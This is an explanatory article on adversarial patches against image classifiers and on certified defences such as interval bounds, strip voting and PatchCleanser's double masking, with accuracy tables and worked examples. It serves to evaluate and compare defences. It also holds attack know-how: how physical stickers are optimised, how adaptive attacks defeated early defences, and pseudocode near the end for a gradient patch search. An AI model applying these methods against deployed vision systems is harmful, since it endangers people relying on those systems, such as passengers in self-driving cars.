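# Testing certified defences against adversarial patches: attack settings, patch placement and worst-case estimates

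## Adversarial patches, proofs of robustness and what an attack can measure

An adversarial patch is a small, contiguous region of an image that an attacker fills with chosen pixel values so that a vision model gives a wrong answer. The rest of the image is unchanged. Security researchers care about patches because an attacker can print one as a sticker and place it where a camera will see it. Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer on a particular image. For other defences, the only evidence of robustness is that the attacks tried so far have failed.

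The best-known physical patch is the printed sticker in *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017). The researchers photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and the image classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added the sticker to the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had designed the sticker by pasting its pattern into many training images at random places, sizes and angles, and adjusting it to raise the average probability of "toaster", so it also works in scenes they never saw.

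Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, worked with image files only. They replaced a square of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of a 299 by 299 image, near a corner and away from the main object. In their first experiment, they computed a new pattern for each image and position. The classifier's label changed in 98% of their trials, but shifting the finished square by a single pixel brought the original label back with high confidence. Unlike Brown's sticker, which has to work on average over positions its user cannot control exactly, this square has to work only once, at one exact position. A guarantee against patches has to hold against that kind of attack too.

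### What the attacker may do

Write x for the original image, a grid of pixel values between 0 and 1, and x′ for the image that the attacker produces. Then

x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. P is a grid that holds 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so it records the placement, and z holds the patch content. The first term keeps the original pixels outside the patch and the second writes the attacker's pixels inside it. Let P range over every permitted placement and z over every permitted content, and the resulting images make up the threat set. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, define the attacker this way, and like most work on certificates they concentrate on one square patch that may sit anywhere in the image.

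A patch has far more possible contents than placements. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020), which presented the first patch certificate, gives the number of placements as (m − n + 1)² for a square patch n pixels wide in a square image m pixels wide. That makes 784 for a 5 by 5 patch on the 32 by 32 photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test set, and 66,564 for Karmon's square. A computer can try every placement in both cases, but it cannot try every possible content. The 5 by 5 patch has 25 pixels with three colour values each, at 256 levels per value, which allows 256⁷⁵ different patches at each of the 784 placements.

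Most earlier research on adversarial images used a different threat set, in which the attacker may alter every pixel, but only slightly. A norm measures the size of the alteration. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change. If an attacker brightens ten pixels of a grey image by 0.5 each, the L0 norm of the change is 10, the L2 norm is about 1.58 and the L-infinity norm is 0.5. A patch attacker changes few pixels but may change each by as much as the pixel range permits. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) therefore treats the patch as a special case of an L0 attack in which the changed pixels form a block.

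The details of the threat set can matter a good deal. Karmon and colleagues obtained their 98% by allowing pixel values outside the valid range, which no image file can store. Their patches that carry over from one image to another removed the original label from all the test images without the range limit, and from 78.9% with it. A proof that assumes values between 0 and 1 does not cover patches that exceed this range. The usual rule on shape works in the defender's favour, since an attacker who controls a square may leave part of it untouched. As Chiang and colleagues point out, a proof for squares therefore also covers every shape that fits inside the square.

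### Robust accuracy and attacked accuracy

Let g(x′) be the final answer of the defended system, meaning the classifier together with whatever masking, voting or cleaning surrounds it, and let y be the correct label. Robust accuracy is the average, over all test images, of

min over P and z of 1[g(x′) = y]

where the bracket counts 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum runs over placement and content together, and it drops to 0 as soon as one pair causes an error. An image that fails at a single one of its 784 placements, with a single content, counts exactly as much against the model as an image that fails everywhere. The attacker may also choose z equal to x and leave the image alone, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the system labels correctly.

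Chiang and colleagues use this definition and add that the quantity is intractable to compute in general. The model's error, as a function of the patch content, has many separate peaks, so a search that can no longer increase the error may have stopped at a minor peak.

Researchers can search for patches that make the model fail, and nearly all of them use gradients to do so. A gradient gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the model's error grows when that value rises slightly. An attacker changes every pixel in the patch slightly in the direction that increases the error, computes the gradient again and repeats. This requires white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the model's parameters and every step of the defence. The system's attacked accuracy under that one attack is the share of test images it still labels correctly afterwards.

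### How the early defences failed

Before 2020, the only evidence for a patch defence was its accuracy under attack. The two leading defences both cleaned the image before passing it to the classifier. Naseer, Khan and Porikli proposed the first in *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018). They observed that neighbouring pixels differ sharply inside adversarial patches (these differences are the "gradients" in the title), so their method dims each pixel in proportion to the local contrast. Jamie Hayes proposed the second, digital watermarking, in the same year. It looks for dense regions of pixels that strongly affect the classifier's error and blanks them out.

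Chiang and colleagues first repeated the original tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In those tests the attacker ignores the cleaning step and computes gradients for the classifier alone, and the defences did roughly as well as their inventors had reported. Chiang and colleagues then took the cleaning step into account. For local gradient smoothing, they computed gradients directly through it. Digital watermarking contains an operation with no usable gradient, so they used a known technique and treated that operation as leaving the image unchanged when computing gradients.

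| Defence | Attacker's gradients take in | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | classifier only | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradient smoothing | cleaning step and classifier | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | classifier only | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | cleaning step and classifier | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The two rows in each pair test the same defence and differ only in the strength of the attack. The attacker in this experiment could place patches only in the corners of the image, so free placement could only have lowered the figures further.

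Defences against adversarial examples have often failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Athalye and colleagues used such attacks to circumvent seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference, and how Tramèr and colleagues later used them to break all thirteen defences they examined. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven patch defences and found that an attacker could get past local gradient smoothing by making the patch smoother, and that adaptive attacks also weakened several newer methods. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested models that interpret infrared images. After the researchers retrained a model to resist a known patch, that patch succeeded 15% of the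 time. When they optimised the patch again, this time against the retrained model, it succeeded 78% of the time.

### What a certificate guarantees

According to Salman, Jain and colleagues in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, failures of this sort motivated certified defences. A certificate replaces the search with bounds that hold for all patch contents at every permitted placement. *CrossCert* (2024) defines the two kinds of certificate.

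Certified recovery guarantees that the defended system returns the correct label for every image in the threat set. Certified detection guarantees only that the system raises a warning whenever a patch causes a wrong label. A warning is useful only to someone who has a fallback, and Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can trigger warnings on purpose to stop the system from answering at all, which is serious in a car with no human driver.

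Researchers also disagree about what a detector must catch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, require a warning for every patched image with a wrong label. Others require one only when the patch changes the label. The two rules differ on images that the model mislabels even without a patch. Suppose a model labels a cliff warning sign as a no-limit sign, and the detector flags the image. A patch could suppress the detector's warning and leave the wrong label in place, which would count as an attack only under the first rule.

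For a recovery defence, certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. A model that answers "toaster" to every picture would earn a proof of stability on every image, but its certified accuracy would equal the share of toasters in the test set. Certified accuracy describes a labelled test set, not any single image that arrives later. Certifying a single image is harder because it may already have a patch on it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier masking defences can never certify an image that a patch has already caused the model to misclassify. Its own method certified 35.1% of such ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide.

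Early certificates were weak. Chiang and colleagues thought theirs was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Levine and Feizi then certified 13.9% of ImageNet test images against 42 by 42 patches, and noted that this was about the same as the 14% accuracy that local gradient smoothing had kept under attack. The comparison is a little misleading, because no attack within the threat set can lower the certified 13.9%, whereas 14% was only the lowest accuracy that attacks had reached so far. For patches covering about 2% of the image, certified accuracy on ImageNet has since risen to 38.3% (Salman and colleagues) and 62.1% (Xiang and colleagues).

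### Two bounds and the gap between them

The relation between these figures follows from looking at one image at a time. If the proof is sound and the system labels the image correctly, then every image in the threat set gets the correct label, so the image also counts towards robust accuracy. If every image in the threat set gets the correct label, then so does whichever one the attacker happened to produce, and the image counts towards attacked accuracy. Averaging over the test set gives

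certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

The chain holds only if all three figures refer to the same defended system and test images, and if the attacker stays inside the threat set that the proof covers. The inequality still holds if the attacker tries fewer placements than the rules permit. The minimum over some placements cannot be lower than the minimum over all of them, so the result is still an upper bound, though perhaps a loose one.

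Now subtract the first figure from the last:

attacked − certified = (attacked − robust) + (robust − certified).

The first bracket measures weakness in the attack, as the share of images for which a successful patch exists but the attacker missed it. The second measures slack in the proof, as the share of images that no patch can make the model misclassify but for which the proof fails. Because robust accuracy is unknown, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy give only the sum of the two brackets, not the size of each.

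In an invented example, a defended system labels 84 of 100 test images correctly, and the proof certifies 55 of those. An attacker tries 20 patch placements on each image and causes the system to mislabel 14 of the 29 uncertified ones, so attacked accuracy is 70%. The other 15 have no certificate, but the attack failed on them. If no patch can make the system mislabel any of these 15, robust accuracy is 70%, and the attack found every vulnerable image while the proof missed 15 robust ones. If each of the 15 can be mislabelled with a patch at some placement the attacker never tried, robust accuracy is 55%, and the proof certified every robust image. Certified accuracy is 55% and attacked accuracy is 70% in both cases, and also if only some of the 15 are vulnerable.

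The 15-point gap between attacked and certified accuracy can come from a weak attack or a loose proof, and only more work on those 15 images can show how much comes from each. If a longer attack succeeds on 6 of them, attacked accuracy falls from 70% to 64%, and at least 6 points of the gap came from the weak attack. If a tighter proof then certifies 5 of the other 9, certified accuracy rises from 55% to 60%, and at least 5 points came from the loose proof. The remaining 4 images are still neither certified nor successfully attacked.

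Both parts of the gap can be large in practice. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) explains why a proof can understate a model's robustness. An exact calculation takes too much computation, so a verifier usually works with a larger, simpler set of images that contains the threat set. If the model withstands the larger set, it also withstands the threat set, but if it fails, the image that fools it may be one that no patch attacker could produce. Using a larger set shaped more closely to patches, Nakagawa and colleagues verified 91% of samples on one model, where earlier methods reached at most 70%, although the model itself was no more robust than before.

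Testing with weak attacks can overestimate robustness. *IAP* (2025) reports a new patch attack that succeeded every time against SAC, a defence that locates and removes patches, while the best older attack in the same comparison succeeded 11.6% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with 5 by 5 patches, Chiang and colleagues found that the digital watermarking defence had an accuracy of 45.3% on clean images and 59.3% under attack. The defence always blanks out some region, and on a clean image that region contains something useful. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so 59.3% could not be a valid estimate of it. An attack that took the defence into account reduced the figure to 15.6%.

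For their own certified defence in the same setting, clean accuracy was 33.9%, attacked accuracy 29.1% and certified accuracy 24.9%. The last two figures bound robust accuracy to within 4.2 points, which is a fairly narrow range, though robust accuracy is low. Some of the gap may be noise, because attacked accuracy was measured on 400 randomly chosen images.

### What is left for an attack to do

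Attacking a certified defence can reveal faults even when the certificate covers every patch placement and content. An attack inside the threat set can succeed on a certified image only if something has gone wrong, such as an error in the code or a mismatch between the system in the proof and the system that runs. Levine and Feizi, who described such an attack as "necessary due diligence", tested their own defence on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and their certified bounds held.

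On the other images, a successful patch proves that the image is not robust, but a failed search leaves the question open. A failed search is only evidence of robustness, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many placements the attacker tried and how well the attack chose the patch's contents at each one. In the invented example, an attacker who tried 20 of the 784 placements has left 764 untested on each of the 15 open images.

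## How a certificate covers every placement

An attacker may stop after trying 20 placements, but a proof has to account for all 784 and for every possible patch content at each one. The first patch certificate did this by calculating, one placement at a time, how far any content could change the model's output. Later defences changed the model's input. Some give the model small pieces of the image and count its outputs as votes. Others blank out one region after another until one of the blanked regions is certain to have covered the patch.

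### Interval bounds, one placement at a time

Chiang and colleagues fix the patch's placement and allow every pixel value inside it to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, while every pixel outside keeps its original value. They then use interval bound propagation to calculate, layer by layer, a range that is sure to contain each number inside the network.

Most layers compute weighted sums of their inputs, Wx + b. If the inputs have ranges with midpoints c and half-widths r, the outputs lie between

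Wc + b − |W|r and Wc + b + |W|r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. Take a unit that doubles a patched pixel and subtracts an unpatched one with value 0.4. The patched pixel has midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.5, so the output lies between −0.4 and 1.6. Many networks then replace negative values with 0, which turns the range into 0 to 1.6. The last layer gives a range for the score of each class. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no content at this placement can change the answer. The image earns its certificate only if it passes at every placement.

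The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic treats each range separately. Suppose two units both copy the same patched pixel, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but subtracting one range of 0 to 1 from another gives −1 to 1. Errors like this build up from layer to layer. Some verifiers use tighter relaxations, such as the semidefinite one that Nakagawa and colleagues adapted to patches. Chiang and colleagues instead train the network so that its ranges stay narrow.

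Having many placements slows training, because the bounds have to be recomputed each time the weights change. For 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, training on every placement took 45.8 hours of processor time on average and gave a certified accuracy of 22.0%. Training on ten random placements took 0.8 hours and gave 18.6%, while training on a single random placement gave 6.1%. The researchers also trained a second network to predict which placements would have the smallest margins. That took 3.7 hours and reached 18.8%, hardly better than choosing at random. Using fewer placements left time to train a larger network, which reached 30.3% in 15.4 hours. Training it on all placements would have taken almost 15 days.

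These shortcuts do not weaken the certificate, because Chiang and colleagues still compute the bounds at all placements when they certify a test image. Sampling placements at that stage would invalidate the proof. A placement left out of training may end up with wider ranges.

Another method merges neighbouring placements partway through the network. For each unit, it keeps only the highest upper bound and the lowest lower bound across 16 adjacent placements, so one calculation covers all 16 from there on. The merged bounds remain valid but are looser. On one CIFAR-10 network, merging cut training time from 18.6 to 13.6 hours but lowered certified accuracy from 25.0% to 20.6%.

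### Counting the votes that a patch can reach

Levine and Feizi classify an image by vote, which avoids having to bound values inside the network. The base model classifies one vertical strip of the image at a time, with everything else blanked out, and each prediction counts as a vote. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 strips, one starting at each column, and strips that run off the right edge continue from the left. The class with the most votes is the final prediction.

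Let the patch be m pixels wide and each strip s pixels wide. If the patch covers columns i to i + m − 1 and a strip covers columns c to c + s − 1, the two overlap exactly when

i − s + 1 ≤ c ≤ i + m − 1.

That range contains m + s − 1 values of c, whatever the value of i. With m = 5 and s = 4, a patch touches eight strips wherever it starts. If it starts at column 10, for example, it touches the strips that start at columns 7 to 14.

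The other 24 strips contain no patched pixel, so their votes cannot change. In the worst case, all eight touched strips voted for the correct class and the attacker moves all eight votes to the same rival. Each move takes one vote from the correct class and gives it to the rival, so the lead shrinks by two. The lead must therefore exceed 2(m + s − 1) = 16.

If the votes are 25 to 7, the worst outcome is 17 to 15 and the answer does not change. At 24 to 8, the worst outcome is a 16–16 tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the lower-numbered class, so a lead of exactly 16 is enough only if the leading class has the lower number. At 23 to 9, the rival could win by 17 to 15. Their base model can also abstain or vote for several classes at once, but the argument still holds because one strip can change any class's count by at most one.

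With these settings, the method certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against 5 by 5 patches, nearly twice the certified accuracy of the best interval-bound model. Its clean accuracy was 83.8%.

Because each strip runs the full height of the image, the proof also covers an attacker who controls all 32 rows of five neighbouring columns, which touch only eight strips. This reduces the 784 patch positions to 28 horizontal ones, but some images fail certification because of an attack that a square patch could not carry out. Square blocks avoid this problem. A 5 by 5 patch touches 64 of the 1,024 possible blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, or about 6%, compared with 25% of the strips. But each block gives the base model only 16 pixels, compared with 128 for a strip. Levine and Feizi tested blocks of many sizes and obtained better certificates from strips.

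PatchGuard and BagCert, two defences from 2021, apply the same idea inside the network. They use models with small receptive fields, so each internal feature depends on only a small window of the image, and a patch can corrupt only the features whose windows it touches. The drawback is that no feature captures much of the object. According to Xiang and colleagues, the best certified defences of this kind had a clean accuracy of around 55% on ImageNet, compared with 80% to 90% for undefended models.

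### Using the positions of the votes

The margin of 16 assumes that every strip the patch touches was voting for the correct class. The defender has the votes and can check whether this is true. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the fixed margin with the more exact check that PatchGuard and BagCert use. For each placement, that check counts the correct class's votes from untouched strips only. It gives every rival class its own votes from untouched strips, plus the votes of all the touched strips. The image passes if the correct class still leads at every placement.

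Write Δ for the number of strips that the patch touches. Suppose that a of them vote for the correct class and b already vote for the rival. The attacker can take a votes away from the correct class, but can add only Δ − b to the rival. The lead therefore has to exceed

Δ + a − b.

This equals 2Δ only if all the touched strips vote for the correct class, and otherwise it is smaller.

The image with 23 correct votes and 9 for one rival failed under the fixed margin, but it can pass when each placement is checked separately. If the wrong votes are three or four strips apart, any eight neighbouring strips include two or three of them. With two, the worst outcome is 23 − 6 = 17 against 9 + 6 = 15. With three, it is 18 against 14. The image therefore passes at every placement, even though its lead is only 14. If the nine wrong votes are side by side, some placement touches eight correct votes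 and the rival can win by 17 to 15. The vote totals are the same in both cases, so whether the proof succeeds depends only on the positions of the votes. The extra check takes little computation, because the base model has already produced all 32 votes and the defender only has to recount them for each placement.

The check is still quite conservative. It assumes that an attacker can choose the vote of every strip the patch touches, even a strip that contains only one column of the patch. It also assumes that a single patch content can turn all eight votes to the same rival at once. Real contents may not be able to do this, but ruling that out would require examining the inside of the network.

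Zhou and colleagues then addressed another source of slack, which arises when a system shows its k most likely labels and the guarantee is only that the correct label stays among them. In their example, 17 pieces of an image produce nine votes for "panda", four for "dog" and four for "cat", and a patch can touch three pieces. If those three pieces had voted for panda, panda could fall to six votes and either rival could rise to seven. Comparing panda with one rival at a time therefore cannot rule out a fall to third place. But the attacker can change only three votes in total, and raising both dog and cat to six, level with panda, would take four, so panda is sure to stay in the top two.

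CostCert adds up the fewest votes an attacker would need to bring k rival labels level with the correct one, and certifies the image if this total exceeds the Δ votes available to the attacker at every placement. Comparing one rival at a time in effect gives the attacker Δ votes for each of ImageNet's 999 wrong labels, or 999Δ in all. On ImageNet with patches 96 pixels wide, CostCert kept a certified accuracy of up to 57.3%, while PatchGuard's fell to zero. CostCert offers no such gain when only the top label counts, because the attacker's best plan is then to give every vote to one rival.

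### Masking the image twice

PatchCleanser, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, works with any image classifier and leaves most of the image visible to it. A blank rectangle, or mask, that covers the whole patch removes everything the attacker did, so the result is identical to the original image masked in the same place. Since the defender does not know where the patch is, the set of masks must include, for every possible placement, at least one that covers the whole patch.

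Along one axis of the image, a mask w pixels long that starts at pixel i covers an m-pixel patch starting at j exactly when i ≤ j ≤ i + w − m. Each mask therefore covers the patch at w − m + 1 starting positions. If the masks start d pixels apart, together they cover every starting position as long as w ≥ m + d − 1.

For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, there are 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 starting positions along each axis. With six masks per axis, each must cover at least 193/6 positions, which rounds up to 33. That gives a step of 33 pixels and masks 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels long. The last mask starts slightly earlier than the step would place it, so that it ends at the edge of the image.

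| Pixels under the mask | Patch starting positions it covers |
|---|---|
| 0–63 | 0–32 |
| 33–96 | 33–65 |
| 66–129 | 66–98 |
| 99–162 | 99–131 |
| 132–195 | 132–164 |
| 160–223 | 160–192 |

Using the same six positions on the vertical axis gives 6 × 6 = 36 square masks, which together cover all 193 × 193 = 37,249 placements.

One round of masking is not enough to recover the correct label, because only one of the 36 masked images may be free of the attacker's pixels, and the classifier may give the other 35 the same wrong label. PatchCleanser therefore proceeds as follows.

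1. It applies each mask on its own and collects 36 predictions. If they all agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each prediction that differs from the majority, keeps the mask that produced it, and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If all 36 of these predictions agree, it returns their label.
3. If no minority prediction passes this test, it returns the majority label.

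The certificate requires the base model to label the original image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. There are 36 single masks and 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs of different masks, so the check uses 666 predictions. If all are correct, PatchCleanser returns the correct label for every patched version of the image.

For any patched version of the image, some mask A covers the patch. The patched image with A in place is the same as the original with A in place, so the prediction under A is correct and stays correct whichever second mask the defence adds. This leaves three cases to check, one for each way PatchCleanser can return a label.

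- It returns a label at step 1 only if all 36 predictions agree. One of them is the prediction under A, which is correct, so the common label is correct.
- It returns a label at step 2 only if all 36 predictions under some first mask D agree. One of these uses A as the second mask. The patch is then covered, so that prediction is correct, and so is the common label.
- Suppose it reached step 3 with a wrong majority label. The prediction under A would then be in the minority, and step 2 would have examined it. All 36 of its second-round predictions are correct, so they agree, and the defence would have returned the correct label at step 2. It could not have reached step 3.

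The argument does not depend on the patch's content, so all 666 predictions use the original image and nobody has to construct a patch.

An ordinary image usually needs only the first 36 predictions, but a patched one may need more than a thousand. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant that needs fewer predictions for patched images. When two masks lead to different labels, it applies both at once and discards any mask whose label differs from the new prediction. On a certified image, a mask that covers the patch is never discarded, because the prediction stays correct when another mask is added. The variant gives the same guarantee but has slightly lower clean accuracy.

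The certificate underestimates robustness mainly because the masks are larger than the patch. A 32-pixel patch covers about 2% of the image and a 64-pixel mask about 8%, so two masks can hide up to 16%. If one pair covers a small bird, the base model will probably misclassify the masked image, and the image can't be certified even if no 32-pixel patch could fool the defence. Masks no larger than the patch would reduce this problem, but the defender would need one for each of the 37,249 placements, and about 694 million predictions to check all the pairs. In practice, the benefit levels off well before that many masks. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 44.3% at their fastest setting, which took 79 milliseconds per image, and 62.2% with 36 masks, which took 672 milliseconds.

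Making the base model better at recognising partly hidden objects can also improve the certificate, without any change to the masks. Xiang and colleagues trained their model on images with two random squares blanked out, and *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explores better ways to train such a model. *PatchCURE* (2023) aims to reduce the computation. It can apply the masks to an intermediate layer instead of the image, so the earlier layers run only once. Those layers need small receptive fields, or the patch would affect features all over the image and no mask could cover them.

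### Can one round of masks be enough?

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes dropping the second round. It places the masks so that every possible patch lies under k different masks, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If all the predictions agree, the system returns the common label. If they disagree and some class appears exactly k times, it returns that class, on the reasoning that those k predictions come from the masks that covered the patch. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the image, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser.

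The four geometric theorems establish when a mask covers a patch, how many masks are needed, and how close one layout comes to the minimum. None of them proves that the vote returns the correct label, and in some simple cases it does not. Suppose the image shows a dog, and the base model predicts "dog" under every mask when there is no patch. The attacker adds a patch that six of the masks cover, so those six predictions are still "dog". If all the others become "toaster", "dog" appears exactly six times and the system returns it. But if the attack fails on one of the other masked images, "dog" appears seven times. The exact count no longer matches, so the system returns the majority label, "toaster", and the slightly weaker attack succeeds.

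A different voting rule would not solve the problem. Suppose the model predicts "dog" under the six masks that cover one corner and "toaster" under the six that cover the opposite corner. A picture of a dog with a patch in the first corner could produce this, and so could a picture of a toaster with a patch in the second. The remaining predictions could be the same in both cases, because the attacker may control them. Any rule that uses only these predictions must give the same answer for both pictures, so it gets at least one wrong. Correct predictions under single masks are therefore not enough to guarantee recovery, and PatchCleanser's second round provides what else is needed.

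They are enough to guarantee detection. If the system returns a wrong label, the prediction under a covering mask disagrees with it, and the system can raise a warning. Xiang and colleagues tested this weaker guarantee using Minority Reports, a detection defence, with PatchCleanser's masks, and certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images at the same patch size. CertMask's 75.5% is close to that figure. Its certified accuracy also falls from 78.6% to 74.0% as k rises from 1 to 6 (for patches covering 3% of the image), as one would expect if every single-mask prediction has to pass the test. The CertMask paper does not state its certification test explicitly, so this is a guess. Without a further proof, though, the 75.5% should not count as certified recovery.

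The claimed reduction in computation is also doubtful. CertMask's running time grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with its square, but CertMask uses many more masks. For a 32-pixel patch and CertMask's 48-pixel masks, the formula in the paper gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for every image. PatchCleanser needs 36 predictions for most clean images and 666 for a complete certificate. The stated minimum number of masks is not a true minimum either. With 64-pixel masks it is seven per axis, while PatchCleanser needs only six, because Lyu and colleagues require the masks to cover patches centred on the edge of the image, even though half of each such patch would lie outside it.

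### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives results for patches that are 32 pixels wide or that cover 2% of a 224-pixel image, which are almost the same size. ViP and VOT are voting defences that, like the one by Salman and colleagues, use vision transformers, a type of network that processes partly blanked images well. MSGreedyCutout is another transformer-based defence, which Lyu and colleagues call the most competitive one before theirs. The second-to-last column shows results for 16-pixel patches where *MRCert* also gives them.

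| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 32 pixels | Certified, 16 pixels | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting | 44.4% | 14.0% | – | Xiang and colleagues |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | – | Xiang and colleagues |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | – | Xiang and colleagues |
| Smoothed vision transformer | 69.3% | 38.3% | – | Zhou and colleagues, *MRCert* |
| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 50.9% | Zhou and colleagues, *MRCert* |
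| ViP | 70.8% | 41.4% | – | Zhou and colleagues, *MRCert* |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 57.8% | Zhou and colleagues, *MRCert* |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | 63.5% | Zhou and colleagues, *MRCert* |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | – | Xiang and colleagues |
| MSGreedyCutout | 82.4% | 64.9% | – | Lyu and colleagues |
| CertMask (recovery not proved) | 84.5% | 75.5% | – | Lyu and colleagues |

The newest defences do not have the highest certified accuracy. PatchCURE gives up some certified accuracy for speed. MRCert requires correct predictions under three masks instead of two, because it is also meant to certify images that already carry a patch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to classifiers that assign several labels to an image, still described PatchCleanser as the best defence for single labels.

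Masking has nearly closed the gap in clean accuracy between defended and undefended models. The vision transformer inside PatchCleanser scores 84.8% on its own and 83.9% with the defence. The gap between clean and certified accuracy is larger. For about 22% of images, PatchCleanser gives the correct answer but cannot prove that a patch will not change it.

### What can void a proof

A certificate holds for the patches that the defender assumed. Suppose the defender uses the 36 masks designed for a 32-pixel patch, but the attacker's patch is 33 pixels wide. Each mask now covers only 32 starting positions along each axis, but the masks are still 33 pixels apart. No mask fully covers a patch that starts at pixel 32, 65, 98 or 131 on at least one axis, so the two-mask argument does not apply to 1,520 of the 36,864 placements.

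Underestimating the patch's width does less damage to certificates based on vote counting than to those based on masks. A patch six pixels wide instead of five touches nine strips, so the lead has to exceed 18 votes instead of 16. An image with a lead of 20 keeps its certificate, and the defender can recheck the other images using the votes already collected. With masks, the defender has to choose a new set and run the model again.

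Assuming too large a patch keeps the guarantee valid but lowers certified accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues assumed a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, four times the actual area, certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62.1% to 46.1%. Allowing other shapes or a second patch also lowers it. On 500 ImageNet images, they certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. They certified 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single square of the same total area. A certificate for one small square does not imply any of these stronger guarantees.

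Resizing an image can enlarge a patch by more than the scale factor. Many systems enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels, a factor of seven, before classifying them. Bicubic interpolation, the usual method, computes each new pixel from a 4 by 4 block of old ones, so pixels just outside the patch change too. A 5-pixel patch can therefore alter a region 55 pixels wide, rather than 35. If the attacker adds the patch before the image is enlarged, masks designed for 35 pixels will often leave part of that region visible. The changes near its edge are small, but the proof requires the clean and attacked images to be identical once masked.

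Errors in the code can break the same condition. If a program adjusts the contrast of the whole image before it applies the masks, a bright patch can shift the average brightness and so change pixels outside the mask that covers it. The certificate would then be invalid even if all 666 predictions were correct. Developers can test for this without attacking the model. They can fill the patch with random values at each of the 37,249 placements, run the program up to the network's input, and check that at least one mask gives exactly the same input as it does for the original image.

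## How gradient attacks fill a patch at a fixed placement

A certificate covers every possible patch content without constructing any, but an attacker has to construct one that works. At a fixed placement, the attacker only has to choose the pixel values inside the patch (3,072 values for a 32×32-pixel patch on a colour image), and improves them in small steps.

### The update rule

The attacker first needs a loss, a number that grows as the model does worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each value in the patch content z, and pixels outside the patch don't change.

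The iterative fast gradient sign method (IFGSM) repeats the update

z ← clip(z + α · sign(∇L))

where α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry (+1, −1 or 0), and clip raises values below 0 to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. Projected gradient descent (PGD) has a more general form,

z ← Π(z + α · d)

where d is either the sign of the gradient or the gradient itself, and Π moves the result to the nearest permitted content. If the only rule is that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, the nearest permitted content is the clipped one, so PGD with sign steps is the same as IFGSM. Other limits on pixel change can require a different projection.

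Here is one step with α = 0.05 for three pixel values:

| Current value | Gradient | After a sign step | After a step by the gradient itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.003 | 0.45 | 0.40015 |
| 0.98 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.03 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.029 |

The sign step moves the first pixel as far as it would if the gradient were a thousand times larger, while the other rule hardly moves it.

The whole attack at one placement P looks like this:

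```
for each of R random starts:
    z = random values between 0 and 1
    repeat T times:
        x' = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z
        G  = gradient of the loss at x' with respect to z
        z  = clip(z + α · sign(G), 0, 1)
        x' = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z
        if g(x') ≠ y: return x'
return "no patch found"
```

The attack stops at the first wrong prediction, which is enough to measure accuracy under attack. An attacker who wants the most damaging patch would continue the search and keep the patch content with the highest loss.

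The attack should clip pixel values to the allowed range at every step. Without clipping, it leaves the threat set, as some of Karmon and colleagues' patches did. Clipping only at the end makes the attack too weak, because the search may have come to rely on a pixel value of 3, and the patch may stop working when that pixel is clipped to 1.

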